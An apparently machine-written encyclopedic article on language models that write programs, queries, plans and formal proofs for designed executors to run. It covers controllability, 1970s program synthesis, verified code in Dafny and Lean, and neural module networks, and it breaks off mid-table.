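# Language models that write code and structured plans for designed systems to run

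## How the work is divided between the model and the system that runs its output

A language model is a computer system, trained on very large amounts of text, that extends a piece of text one word or word fragment at a time. It can answer a question directly or write something for another system to run. In the second case, a person makes a request in ordinary language, the model writes a short program, a database query or a plan, and conventional software runs it and returns the result. Engineers can say exactly what the conventional software will do with a given input, but much less about what the model will do. Researchers disagree about how much control the whole arrangement gives its users.

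The practice is slightly older than today's chat assistants. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces it to systems such as LaMDA, a dialogue model with access to a calculator and a translator, and Codex, which could solve problems by generating code. In 2022 and 2023, researchers used worked examples and instructions to get unmodified models to use tools. They then began to train models on records of successful tool use, and since 2024 many have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when a whole series of steps ends well.

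### Learned and designed components

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right word likelier. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and nobody decides what any single weight should be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out how such networks work internally, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A *learned component* is a part of a system produced by such training. Its behaviour follows from its training data, and no written set of rules describes it.

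Simple addition shows how different a trained model is from a program. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while a parallel path determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the research company Goodfire, describes another mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. In this account, the model represents numbers as positions on a set of circles, where each circle records the remainder after division by a particular number. To add 6 and 8, the network computes the remainder of the sum for 2 (which is 0), for 5 (which is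 4), for 10 (also 4) and so on, all at once, and the positions together identify 14. The same mechanism works out which month comes six months after August. Goodfire could change the model's answers by moving the positions, but only by enlarging the circles to many times their natural size, and it calls its account incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark's earlier paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported numbers laid out along a helix in three mid-sized models.

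These findings cover only simple arithmetic, yet each took a research project. As of 2025, Anthropic's method needed a few hours of human effort to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words, and it captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

Language models have recently become able to read weights to some extent. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks to build, repair and analyse. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 test cases, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer. But 241 of its 243 failures involved networks whose weights came from training on data, as a language model's do. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each,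 and no tools. The model correctly identified that one network's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, it still found the two groups but attached the wrong class names to them, apparently from memory of the usual order. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) had similarly mixed results. In 14 of 20 attempts, Claude could name the Atari game that a network of 13,586 weights had learned to play. But when asked which language a network had been trained on, it always answered "English", even for networks trained on Python code. A code-writing model the size of Llama 3.1 8B has several hundred thousand times as many weights as the Atari network, and the largest models have more.

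A *designed component* is a part whose behaviour engineers specified rule by rule. Examples include the interpreter for the programming language Python, database engines and logic solvers. In Python, an asterisk between two whole numbers means multiplication, and the interpreter multiplies them on every run. Designed components have bugs, sometimes serious ones, but an engineer can trace a bug to the lines of code that cause it and rewrite them.

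### Request, artifact, result

The arrangement joins one component of each kind, and two equations describe it:

*a* = M(*q*)

*y* = E(*a*)

Here *q* is the request in ordinary language and M is the model. The *artifact*, *a*, is whatever the model writes for the other system to run. E is the *executor*, the designed component that runs the artifact, and *y* is the result. The step from *q* to *a* is the *translation*.

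The first equals sign is a simplification. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can yield different artifacts on different days. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a system that makes the point neatly. A model writes a plan, and a compiler turns the plan into a Python program. Given the same valid plan and the same inputs, the compiler produces an identical program every time, but the model may write a different valid plan on the next run. (If the executor consults a live database or the web, whatever it finds there is an input too.)

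In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had models write Python programs to solve school arithmetic problems. One problem is to find how much money Olivia has left if she starts with 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The program below solves it and is one of the worked examples in their prompt. The model follows the form of these examples when it writes programs for new questions. The examples leave out the final answer because Python computes it by running the program.

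| Line of the program | What Python stores | What a reader can check against the question |
|---|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | 23 | Olivia starts with 23 dollars |
| `bagels = 5` | 5 | She buys five |
| `bagel_cost = 3` | 3 | The price is for one bagel, not for the lot |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | 15 | A price per bagel calls for multiplication |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | 8 | Spending reduces what she has |
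| `answer = money_left` | 8 | The question asks what remains, not what she spent |

Python does only the work in the middle column. It would run the program just as well if the variable `bagel_cost` were named `x3`. The descriptive names help both the reader and the model. Gao and colleagues chose them to keep the code tied to the things in the question.

Mistakes in the right-hand column can go unnoticed. If the model left out a bracket, the program would not be *well-formed*, meaning that it would break Python's grammar, and the interpreter would stop with an error. But if the model took 3 dollars as the price of all five bagels and wrote `money_spent = bagel_cost`, Python would return 20 without an error. That program has *operational success*, meaning that it parses, runs and returns a result, but it lacks *translation fidelity* because it does not mean what the request meant.

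Gao and colleagues print a mistake made by a model reasoning in ordinary prose. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. The model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them and got 62 instead of 74. It calculated correctly from the wrong expression, so Python would have given the same answer. Using an interpreter does remove calculation errors, and Gao and colleagues found that this raised accuracy, most of all when the numbers were large.

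Programs are the most general artifacts because they can set out any sequence of computations. A formula states conditions and leaves the method to a solver. Given *x* + 5 × 3 = 23, an equation solver finds that *x* is 8. A query describes the records someone wants, such as every bagel sale on Tuesday, and a database engine finds them. A plan lists actions in order for a robot or another program to carry out. A tool call names one operation that engineers have made available, such as a refund, and supplies details like the customer and the amount.

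In the arrangement described so far, the model writes once and the executor runs once. PlanCompiler works this way, and if execution fails, the system does not ask the model to try again. Many newer systems use a loop. The executor's result goes back to the model, which uses it to write a second artifact, *a*₂ = M(*q*, *a*₁, *y*₁), and so on until the task is finished. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary code that runs this loop the "harness". It assembles the model's input, processes its output and calls the tools. The harness is also a designed component, but in a loop the model's choices build on one another, so a reader who wants to know why the system did something has to go through a series of artifacts.

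### Two other ways to use a model

The simplest alternative has no executor. The model reads the bagel question and writes "8", or a paragraph of reasoning that ends in 8. In symbols, *y* = M(*q*). A reader can check the reasoning, but the model may not have used it to get the answer, as its account of adding 36 and 59 showed.

In the other alternative, people write the program, and the program calls the model at fixed points. *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this type for yes-or-no questions that depend on facts scattered over several paragraphs, such as whether the members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests. A Python program uses the model to score how well each paragraph in a large collection fits the question, and keeps the best. It then has the model write one step of reasoning at a time, using a single paragraph,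 and extends whichever chain of steps scores highest until an answer appears. The program keeps track of its progress and gives the model only what the current step needs. The model OPT-175B answered 66.4% of questions correctly this way, compared with 60.1% when it reasoned in one go.

Because people had laid out the steps, they could test and replace each one separately. Schlag and colleagues first asked the model whether a paragraph was relevant, and it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They switched to a scoring method, which ranked the right paragraph first out of a hundred 79% of the time. However, somebody has to know the procedure in advance, and Schlag and colleagues recommend the approach for settings where people understand well how a query should be processed.

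A model that writes its own program chooses which operations to use for each new question and in what order, so it does not need to be given a procedure. Gao and colleagues give the model worked examples of what a program should look like, and Python defines what each operation does. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a similar distinction between workflows, in which predefined code directs the model, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. Working products often combine the two by letting the model write its own steps inside a harness that determines when it may act.

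### What control means

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that lets a person or other outside agent intervene in how a system works. It requires the system to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. In the specification's engineering sense, control means comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any difference. *Controllability* here means the four abilities people need for such control: to predict, inspect, constrain and correct what the system does. The division of work between the model and the system that runs its output affects each ability differently.

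Anyone who knows a little Python can predict the result of the bagel program before it runs, but predicting which program the model will write is harder. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers."

People can inspect the code and plans that a model writes. *RVLM* (2026) describes a system for analysing medical images in which a model writes Python and a log keeps each prompt, piece of code and output. A clinician can inspect the contents of any named variable. But some variables hold image descriptions written by another model, and for these the log shows the description without showing how the model reached it. *NormCode* (2025) presents a planning language that separates the steps a model performs from those that only rearrange data. The paper calls the resulting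 plans "auditable by construction."

Engineers constrain the system by limiting what the executor will accept. In *SCOPE* (2026), a theorem-proving system, the model can write only chains of operations from a restricted vocabulary, and an exact engine checks each operation while running it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes what ordinary code does when a user asks the coding agent Claude Code to rework a function. The code checks that the files are inside the permitted project, determines whether a change needs the user's approval, and logs the change. Such limits apply whatever the model writes, as long as the engineers foresaw the kind of action that needed limiting.

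Correcting an artifact can be easy. If bagels in fact cost 4 dollars, a reader can change one digit, run the program again and get 3. An expert using RVLM can likewise alter the code and rerun the analysis on a different part of the image. But these edits don't change the model's weights, so the model may make the same mistake on the next request.

Two claims about this division of work recur in the literature under various names. The *restoration claim* is that when models write artifacts for designed executors, people regain control that they lack over end-to-end learned systems. On this view, people can read, restrict and repair the artifact even if they never learn how the model came to write it.

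The *relocation claim* is that the opacity has only moved to the step where the model writes the artifact. On this view, people still cannot explain or foresee the choice that the executor carries out, and carrying it out exactly does not make it a good choice.

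## Correctness by construction, from the 1970s to machine-checked code by language models

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, researchers tried to build systems that would write programs without any opaque step. A person would write a *specification*, which states exactly what a program must achieve but leaves open how. A designed component would then work out the program by explicit rules of logic. *Correctness by construction* means building a program in steps that each preserve agreement with its specification, so that the finished program agrees with it too.

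The field was called automatic programming. In the 1950s, the term had covered assemblers and compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions (Rich and Waters, 1992, *Approaches to Automatic Programming*). The later researchers wanted to start from something further removed from the machine. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) gives the example of a whole-number square root: for a non-negative whole number *n*, find a whole number *z* such that *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)². If *n* is 10, then *z* is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. A reader can use this formula to check any proposed answer, but it doesn't give a method for finding one.

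### Extracting a program from a proof

A specification of this kind amounts to a theorem that every legal input has an output meeting the condition. Some proofs show that an object exists without showing how to find it. Mathematicians can prove that the first player has a winning strategy in the board game Hex, for example, but the proof does not give the moves. A *constructive* proof includes a way to find the object. Manna and Waldinger (1992), in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, restrict proofs so that proving an output exists also yields a method for computing it, and that method becomes the program.

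Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, did this with QA3, a program that searched for proofs using a rule called resolution. Resolution derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R", which is valid because P is either true or false. To prove a theorem, QA3 assumed the opposite and applied the rule until it reached a contradiction. Green attached a placeholder to the assumption to record the values that the proof gave to the unknown output.

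In one of Green's examples, an object is at position *b*, and the axioms state that a robot can push it from *b* to *c* and from *c* to *d*. The theorem is that some state exists in which the object is at *d*. By the time QA3 reaches a contradiction, the placeholder contains "push from *b* to *c*, then push from *c* to *d*", a two-step program for the robot.

Programs also need branches. In another example, an action takes a machine from *a* to either *b* or *c*, and nobody knows which in advance. Reaching the goal from *b* takes a different action than reaching it from *c*. A plain proof shows that one of the two sequences will work, but not which one. However, resolution combines the two cases using the statement "the machine is at *b*", which a program can test when it runs. Green added axioms for a conditional operation, and the answer became an instruction to take one action if the machine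 is at *b* and the other if it is not.

A proof must use mathematical induction to yield a program that repeats steps. To prove that something holds for every whole number, a mathematician may consider one number and assume that it holds for all smaller ones. In a program, this assumption becomes recursion, in which the program calls itself on a smaller input. QA3 could not find suitable induction axioms, so the user had to write them. The user also had to name the function and state how many inputs it took.

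With this help, QA3 wrote a program that puts two numbers in order. Sorting a list of any length was harder, even though Green had split the task in two by specifying a separate function that merges one element into a sorted list. Green could find the proof by hand, but QA3 did not find it in a reasonable time. It succeeded after he rewrote the axioms.

In the same year, Waldinger and Lee (1969) described PROW, a system that took specifications in predicate calculus, a formal language with expressions such as "for all" and "there exists", and produced LISP programs. They wrote that these programs "do not have to be debugged." According to Green, PROW kept facts about the programming language out of the proof. A separate post-processor turned the finished proof into code and converted recursion into loops.

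### Deriving integer division

Manna and Waldinger made induction one of the rules of deduction, alongside resolution. Their 1978 paper describes no working system, but it does contain a complete derivation of whole-number division. With the letters changed, the specification is as follows. Given whole numbers *a* ≥ 0 and *b* > 0, find whole numbers *q* and *r* such that

*a* = *bq* + *r*, *r* ≥ 0 and *r* < *b*.

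For *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, the quotient *q* is 3 and the remainder *r* is 1. The derivation keeps a table in which each row pairs a goal with an output that is correct if the goal is true. It ends when some row has the goal "true". This shortened version derives div, the program for the quotient.

| Goal | Output if the goal holds | How the row arises |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = *bq* + *r*, *r* ≥ 0, *r* < *b* | *q* | The specification |
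| *a* = *r*, *r* ≥ 0, *r* < *b* | 0 | Try *q* = 0 in the specification |
| *a* < *b* | 0 | Set *r* to *a*, which is known to be at least 0 |
| *a* − *b* = *bp* + *r*, *r* ≥ 0, *r* < *b* | *p* + 1 | Try *q* = *p* + 1 in the specification |
| *a* ≥ *b* | div(*a* − *b*, *b*) + 1 | Induction |
| true | if *a* < *b* then 0, else div(*a* − *b*, *b*) + 1 | Resolution |

The fourth goal is the original specification with *a* − *b* in place of *a*. Since *b* is positive, *a* − *b* is smaller than *a*, so the proof can assume by induction that div already works for it. The assumption covers only legal inputs, so *a* − *b* must not be negative, which leaves the condition *a* ≥ *b*. Resolution then joins the goals *a* < *b* and *a* ≥ *b*. One of them always holds, and the test for which one becomes the program's branch.

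The last row is the finished program. Given 7 and 2, it computes div(5, 2) + 1, then div(3, 2) + 2, then div(1, 2) + 3, and returns 3. The same proof yields a program for the remainder if the output column follows *r* instead of *q*.

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, taught programmers to carry out such derivations by hand. In *A Discipline of Programming* (1976), the programmer develops a program and its proof together, using what the proof requires as a guide to the code. The central idea for loops is the *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass.

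One way to find an invariant is to drop the part of the specification that is hard to achieve immediately. In division, *a* = *bq* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0 are easy to achieve by setting *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*. These two conditions become the invariant, and the dropped condition, *r* < *b*, determines when the loop stops. While *r* is at least *b*, each pass subtracts *b* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. The equation still holds because *b*(*q* + 1) + (*r* − *b*) = *bq* + *r*. The remainder cannot become negative, because a pass happens only if *r* is at least *b*. It also shrinks with each pass, so the loop must end, and at that point all three conditions hold.

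For *a* = 7 and *b* = 2, the loop runs as follows.

| Passes completed | *q* | *r* | 2*q* + *r* | Is *r* < 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Yes, so the loop stops |

The table tests one pair of numbers, while the argument before it covers every legal pair.

If the person writing the specification forgets the condition *r* < *b*, every row of the table becomes an acceptable answer, including the first. A program that only sets *q* to 0 and *r* to *a* is then provably correct, although it answers "7 divided by 2" with "0, remainder 7". Manna and Waldinger's method would produce this program, because the goal in the third row reduces to *a* ≥ 0, which is given, so the derivation ends there with the output 0.

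Every step of that proof is correct, but a proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. The *specification problem* is that such a proof cannot reveal when the specification differs from what somebody wanted.

### Transformations and dialogue

Other researchers started from a program instead of a formula. Burstall and Darlington (1977) described rules for turning a simple, clear and "hopefully correct" program into a faster one. Two of their rules are unfolding, which replaces a call to a function with the function's definition, and folding, which does the reverse. For example, a program might double every number in a list and then add up the results, going through the list twice. Unfolding both functions shows that the total is twice the first number plus the doubled total of the rest. The second part is the original problem on a shorter list, so folding turns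 it into a recursive call, and the new program goes through the list once.

Each such step leaves the results unchanged, so any error in the starting program survives as well. *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations* shows that the rules can reduce the depth of a program's recursion by at most a constant factor, so they cannot turn linear search, which looks at items one after another, into binary search, which halves the range each time. Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, applied transformation rules directly to specifications in a running system called DEDALUS. Many of its rules encoded knowledge about a subject such as numbers or lists.

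PSI, a group project of the mid-1970s, came closest to the way people use language models today. According to *A Summary of the PSI Program Synthesis System*, users described simple programs through a dialogue that could include English, examples of inputs and outputs, and partial traces of what the program should do. One module parsed the English, another drew inferences from the examples, and a third managed the conversation. A fourth built a model of the desired program, which two more modules, a coder and an "efficiency expert", refined into code in the programming languages LISP or SAIL.

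PSI therefore handled translation entirely with designed components, so its builders could in principle trace a misunderstanding to a particular rule in a module. But they had to supply the rules, and PSI covered only simple symbolic computation. Rich and Waters judged in 1992 that conversing in natural language was still far beyond what machines could do.

### Why progress stalled

Searching for proofs took a lot of computation because a prover can apply many rules to many statements at each step. With ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps. In one of Manna and Waldinger's examples, resolution can combine a single goal and a single assertion in four ways, three of which do not advance the proof. They give a rule that excludes those three, but such rules only slow the growth in the number of possible sequences. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis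 Systems*, a proposal from the research institute SRI, attributed the "disappointing performance" of earlier work partly to weak theorem provers.

Rich and Waters reported that no method of automated deduction could yet prove the theorems needed for programs of realistic size. Builders of deductive systems usually responded by asking the user to guide the search, but Rich and Waters remarked that people who want to avoid programming probably also want to avoid proving theorems. They added that the search for a proof does not favour efficient programs. The division program, for example, is correct but needs 500 million subtractions to divide a billion by two.

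Specifications turned out to be hard to write and to read. Rich and Waters give the example of a program that reads a string of characters and returns the value of the octal (base-eight) number in it, or −1 if there is none. They describe the program in two English sentences and also in several dense logical formulas, and they concede that it is far from obvious that one of the formulas guarantees the right value. The English is easier to read but leaves questions open, such as whether the number may have a minus sign. If it may, −1 could be either a valid result or a report of failure.

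Larger programs raise many more such questions. Rich and Waters give the example of a cash machine. It is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and receives money, but a complete specification would also need to cover every screen, every possible error in the machine or the communication lines, and protection against fraud inside the bank. They conclude that requirements can never be complete and that whoever implements them has to make a good-faith effort to satisfy their spirit. A theorem prover checks only the stated conditions, so it accepts any program that meets them, including a division program that always returns 0.

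Barstow (1984), in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, found a related difficulty at the oil-services company Schlumberger. Barstow's group examined programs, 50 to 200 pages long, that estimate the contents of rock from measurements taken in oil wells. About a quarter of the calculating code did the central mathematics, and the rest dealt with special situations, such as a result implying that more than 100% of the pore space held water. The programs were complex because they drew on a great deal of knowledge about geology and instruments, and this knowledge kept changing. Designing algorithms, the main concern of most research in the field, was not the hard part. The group built a system that wrote programs from equations, but it was never widely used because it could express too little besides equations.

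In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineer David Parnas called automatic programming a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. On this view, a specification detailed enough to determine a program is a kind of program, and somebody has to write it and find its mistakes. Spreadsheets let office workers get results without hiring programmers, but Rich and Waters similarly observe that maintaining a complex spreadsheet is very much like maintaining a program.

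### The dispute over proofs that nobody reads

Some computer scientists doubted that formal proofs could give anyone confidence in software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process: they explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalize it and use it. This process catches errors that the author missed. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and *Time* announced the result before the proof failed.

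De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs cannot go through this process. The proofs are long, tedious and of little interest to anyone else, so nobody reads them, and people can only accept them "as a pure act of faith." They also raised the specification problem. Requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so some step between the two must be informal.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied at the time with a *Letter to the Editor*, later said the paper made excellent observations. But he thought it contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

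*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) returned to the dispute thirty years later. It quotes a 1979 reply by W. D. Maurer, who argued that people could learn to trust a proof checker just as they have learned to trust compilers, whose machine code nobody reads. Maurer also distinguished program correctness, where the program meets its specification, from specification correctness, where the specification meets the user's expectations. Only program correctness can be formally proved, and a program needs both.

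By 2009, some evidence supported Maurer's position. Asperti and colleagues list machine-checked proofs about an optimizing compiler and parts of operating systems, and one of the four-colour theorem. They also describe a case in which the social process had failed. Thomas Hales had used extensive computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After three years, the referees believed the proof but could not check it completely. Hales then started a project to have a computer check it.

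These successes showed that a designed component could check the proofs that De Millo and colleagues thought no one would read, but the informal step was still necessary.

### Language models that write code with proofs

A language model can write the division program immediately, because its training data contain many versions of it. The code may be identical to the derived program, but the way the model produced it does not guarantee that it is correct. In Manna and Waldinger's table, each row follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, so a reader can retrace the derivation. A reader cannot do this with a model's weights, and any explanation the model adds may not describe how it wrote the code.

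However, if a model writes a program together with a proof, a checker can confirm the proof without any information about the model or how it found the program. A program whose proof passes has the same guarantee as a derived program. In the 1970s a designed component had to search for the proof, which was the computationally demanding part. A learned component can now do that search, so the designed component only has to check the result.

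Dafny is a programming language made for such checks. This is the division program in Dafny:

```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures a == b * q + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == b * q + r && r >= 0
  {
    q := q + 1;
    r := r - b;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with `requires` and `ensures` are the specification, and the `invariant` line states the loop invariant from Dijkstra's method. Dafny's verifier turns the program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver must prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, that the loop ends, and that the result then satisfies the `ensures` line. If it cannot prove all four, Dafny reports an error. Verus works similarly for programs in Rust, a language common in systems software. Lean leaves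 more to the author, who supplies a proof, often with the help of automated tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the resulting proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code for each one, with a proof that the code met it. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differ between languages, so these rates are not directly comparable, but Dafny's solver does handle many steps automatically that a Lean proof has to include. Adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly change the results. On the easier task of completing the verification of existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

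*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can write specifications. For each of its 189 programming tasks in Lean, a model has to produce the code, the specification and the proof. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a successful proof for 3.6%. Its specifications were adequate in 51.0% of cases, meaning that they neither allowed wrong results nor excluded right ones. The proof scores come from models more than a year old, and models have since become far better at writing proofs in Lean. Better proofs do not fix inadequate specifications, since a program can be proved to meet a specification that is itself inadequate.

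An inadequate specification can be hard to notice. If someone deletes `< b` from the `ensures` line above, Dafny still accepts the program. It then also accepts a version with no loop that always returns 0 and *a*. A contradictory `requires` line, such as one that demands a *b* both greater and less than zero, is worse because no input satisfies it, so the verifier accepts any result. Dafny and Lean also let an author assume a statement without proving it. This is convenient during development, but anyone who relies on a finished proof has to check for unproved assumptions.

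*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to exclude specifications that give away the implementation or that a trivial program can satisfy. For each of 161 problems, the model must first write a specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a hidden one that people wrote. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The models tested completed almost none of the problems from start to finish.

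This test is stringent, but it requires someone to have already written the right specification. In ordinary use there is no such specification to compare with. People can still test a specification by trying wrong answers on it, though they have to think of an answer that exposes the error. For example, the weakened specification of division accepts "0, remainder 7" for 7 divided by 2, which shows that a condition is missing. A later section covers the errors that models make when they turn ordinary language into logic.

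### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provided a very large test of trust in a checker. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero has a real part of one half, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it correct the next day, after several independent checks.

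Reading 17 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. But to know what the proof establishes, a mathematician only has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a few-line statement of the hypothesis. The reader also has to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the proof assumes only the usual axioms, and software can list the axioms that a proof uses.

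A version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. The shorter one is about as long as the largest formal proofs that Asperti and colleagues counted in 2009, which had some 75,000 lines. People could study a proof of that length over time, but its correctness does not depend on whether they do.

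De Millo and colleagues had argued that a proof nobody can read cannot convince anyone. In this case a checker established that the proof was valid, and people only had to confirm that the checker was sound and the statement was the right one. Mathematicians were well prepared to judge the statement because the Riemann hypothesis is short and dates from 1859. Most software has no short, familiar statement of what must be proved. A bank that orders a program for its cash machines has to write a new specification, which will be much longer than the Riemann hypothesis, and few people outside the project will ever examine it.

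## Modular networks and visual programs, and whether the modules do what their names say

Python multiplies correctly and Lean's kernel checks proofs correctly because engineers wrote rules for both tasks. Nobody has written rules that reliably find a dog in a photograph, so a system that answers questions about pictures needs learned components to recognize what is in them, even if a program sets out the steps. The program may be easy to read, but some of its operations are neural networks, and a network named `find` may not locate objects.

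### Neural module networks

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) proposed assembling small reusable networks, called modules, into a new network for each question. "Where is the dog?" and "What colour is the dog?" would both use the module for dogs.

Most modules pass each other *attention maps*, which are grids laid over the image with a number at each position. The number should be high where the relevant thing is and low elsewhere. An "attend" module makes a map from the image, and a "classify" module uses the image and a map to choose a label, such as a colour. Later papers call them "find" and "describe", so the layout for a question about the dog's colour is `describe[color](find[dog])`.

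To get a layout, an off-the-shelf parser analyses the grammar of the question, and fixed rules turn the analysis into an arrangement of modules. The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" gives this one:

| Module | Input | Intended output |
|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | The image | A map that is high on red shapes |
| attend[circle] | The image | A map that is high on circles |
| re-attend[above] | The circle map | A map that is high above the circles |
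| combine[and] | The red map and the shifted circle map | A map that is high only where both are high |
| measure[is] | The combined map | "Yes" if the map is high anywhere |

The last column gives only what each module is intended to do. The training data consist of images, questions and answers, and training adjusts all the modules in a layout together to make the right answer more likely. The data don't label which shapes are red, so attend[red] can learn to pick out red things only because it appears in the layouts of questions about them. Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience".

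The modular network correctly answered 90.6% of SHAPES, a set of yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes. A conventional network got 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer would have got 63.0%. The maps that Andreas and colleagues looked at also seemed right. When they left the longest questions out of training, the modular network still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

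Photographs were harder. The modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that read only the question. The full system reached 54.8% by combining the modules' answer with that of a question-reading network. This second network could supply likely guesses, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear, and the layout would not show its influence.

### Learning the layout

The parser often misread complicated questions. It reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), which leaves out the work day. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained a network to write the layout instead. It reads the question and outputs one module name after another. For each module it also decides how much weight to give each word of the question, and the module receives the weighted sum

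*x* = *α*₁*w*₁ + *α*₂*w*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*w*ₙ

where *w*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the *i*th word and the weights *α*ᵢ add up to 1. A "find" module that should look for a ball would ideally put nearly all the weight on "ball".

The network was trained in two stages. It first imitated layouts that hand-written rules had produced, then tried other layouts, with reinforcement learning favouring those that led to right answers. Hu and colleagues tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with questions that take many steps. One question asks the size of a cylinder, and to locate it the network has to start from a big sphere, find a brown metal object to its left, and then look further left. The older type of module network, using the rule-made layouts, scored 72.1%. The new one scored 78.9% after imitation and 83.7% after the second stage. Without layouts to imitate, it reached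 only 69.0%.

The second stage helped most with comparing the colours of two objects, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 82.8%. The rule-made layouts were evidently not the best for these modules. But a learned component now chose the layouts, which had previously followed rules that people could read.

Hu and colleagues fixed the behaviour of two modules. "And" takes the smaller of two maps' values at each position, and "or" takes the larger. They left most of the others free to compute whatever helped. In one of their examples, a "find" module that should have looked for a "metallic red thing" also gave weight to the word "right". The next module would look to the right of the red thing, so "find" could favour the left half of the image. This shortcut was sensible, but it meant the module was no longer just finding red metal things.

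### Testing whether "find" finds

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how well modules' outputs matched their names. Earlier work had mostly looked at a few examples. They used NLVR2, in which a system must judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

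equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

"Find" should mark every dog and "filter" should keep the black ones. The statement is true if the two counts are equal.

The researchers gave the networks correct programs, so bad layouts could not explain any errors. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have picked out. The score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the module's chosen boxes that were right, with recall *R*, the share of the right boxes that it chose:

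F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect score is 1, but the modules had to choose among boxes proposed by a separate detector, so their average could not exceed 0.89.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | F1, all modules | F1, "find" |
|---|---|---|---|
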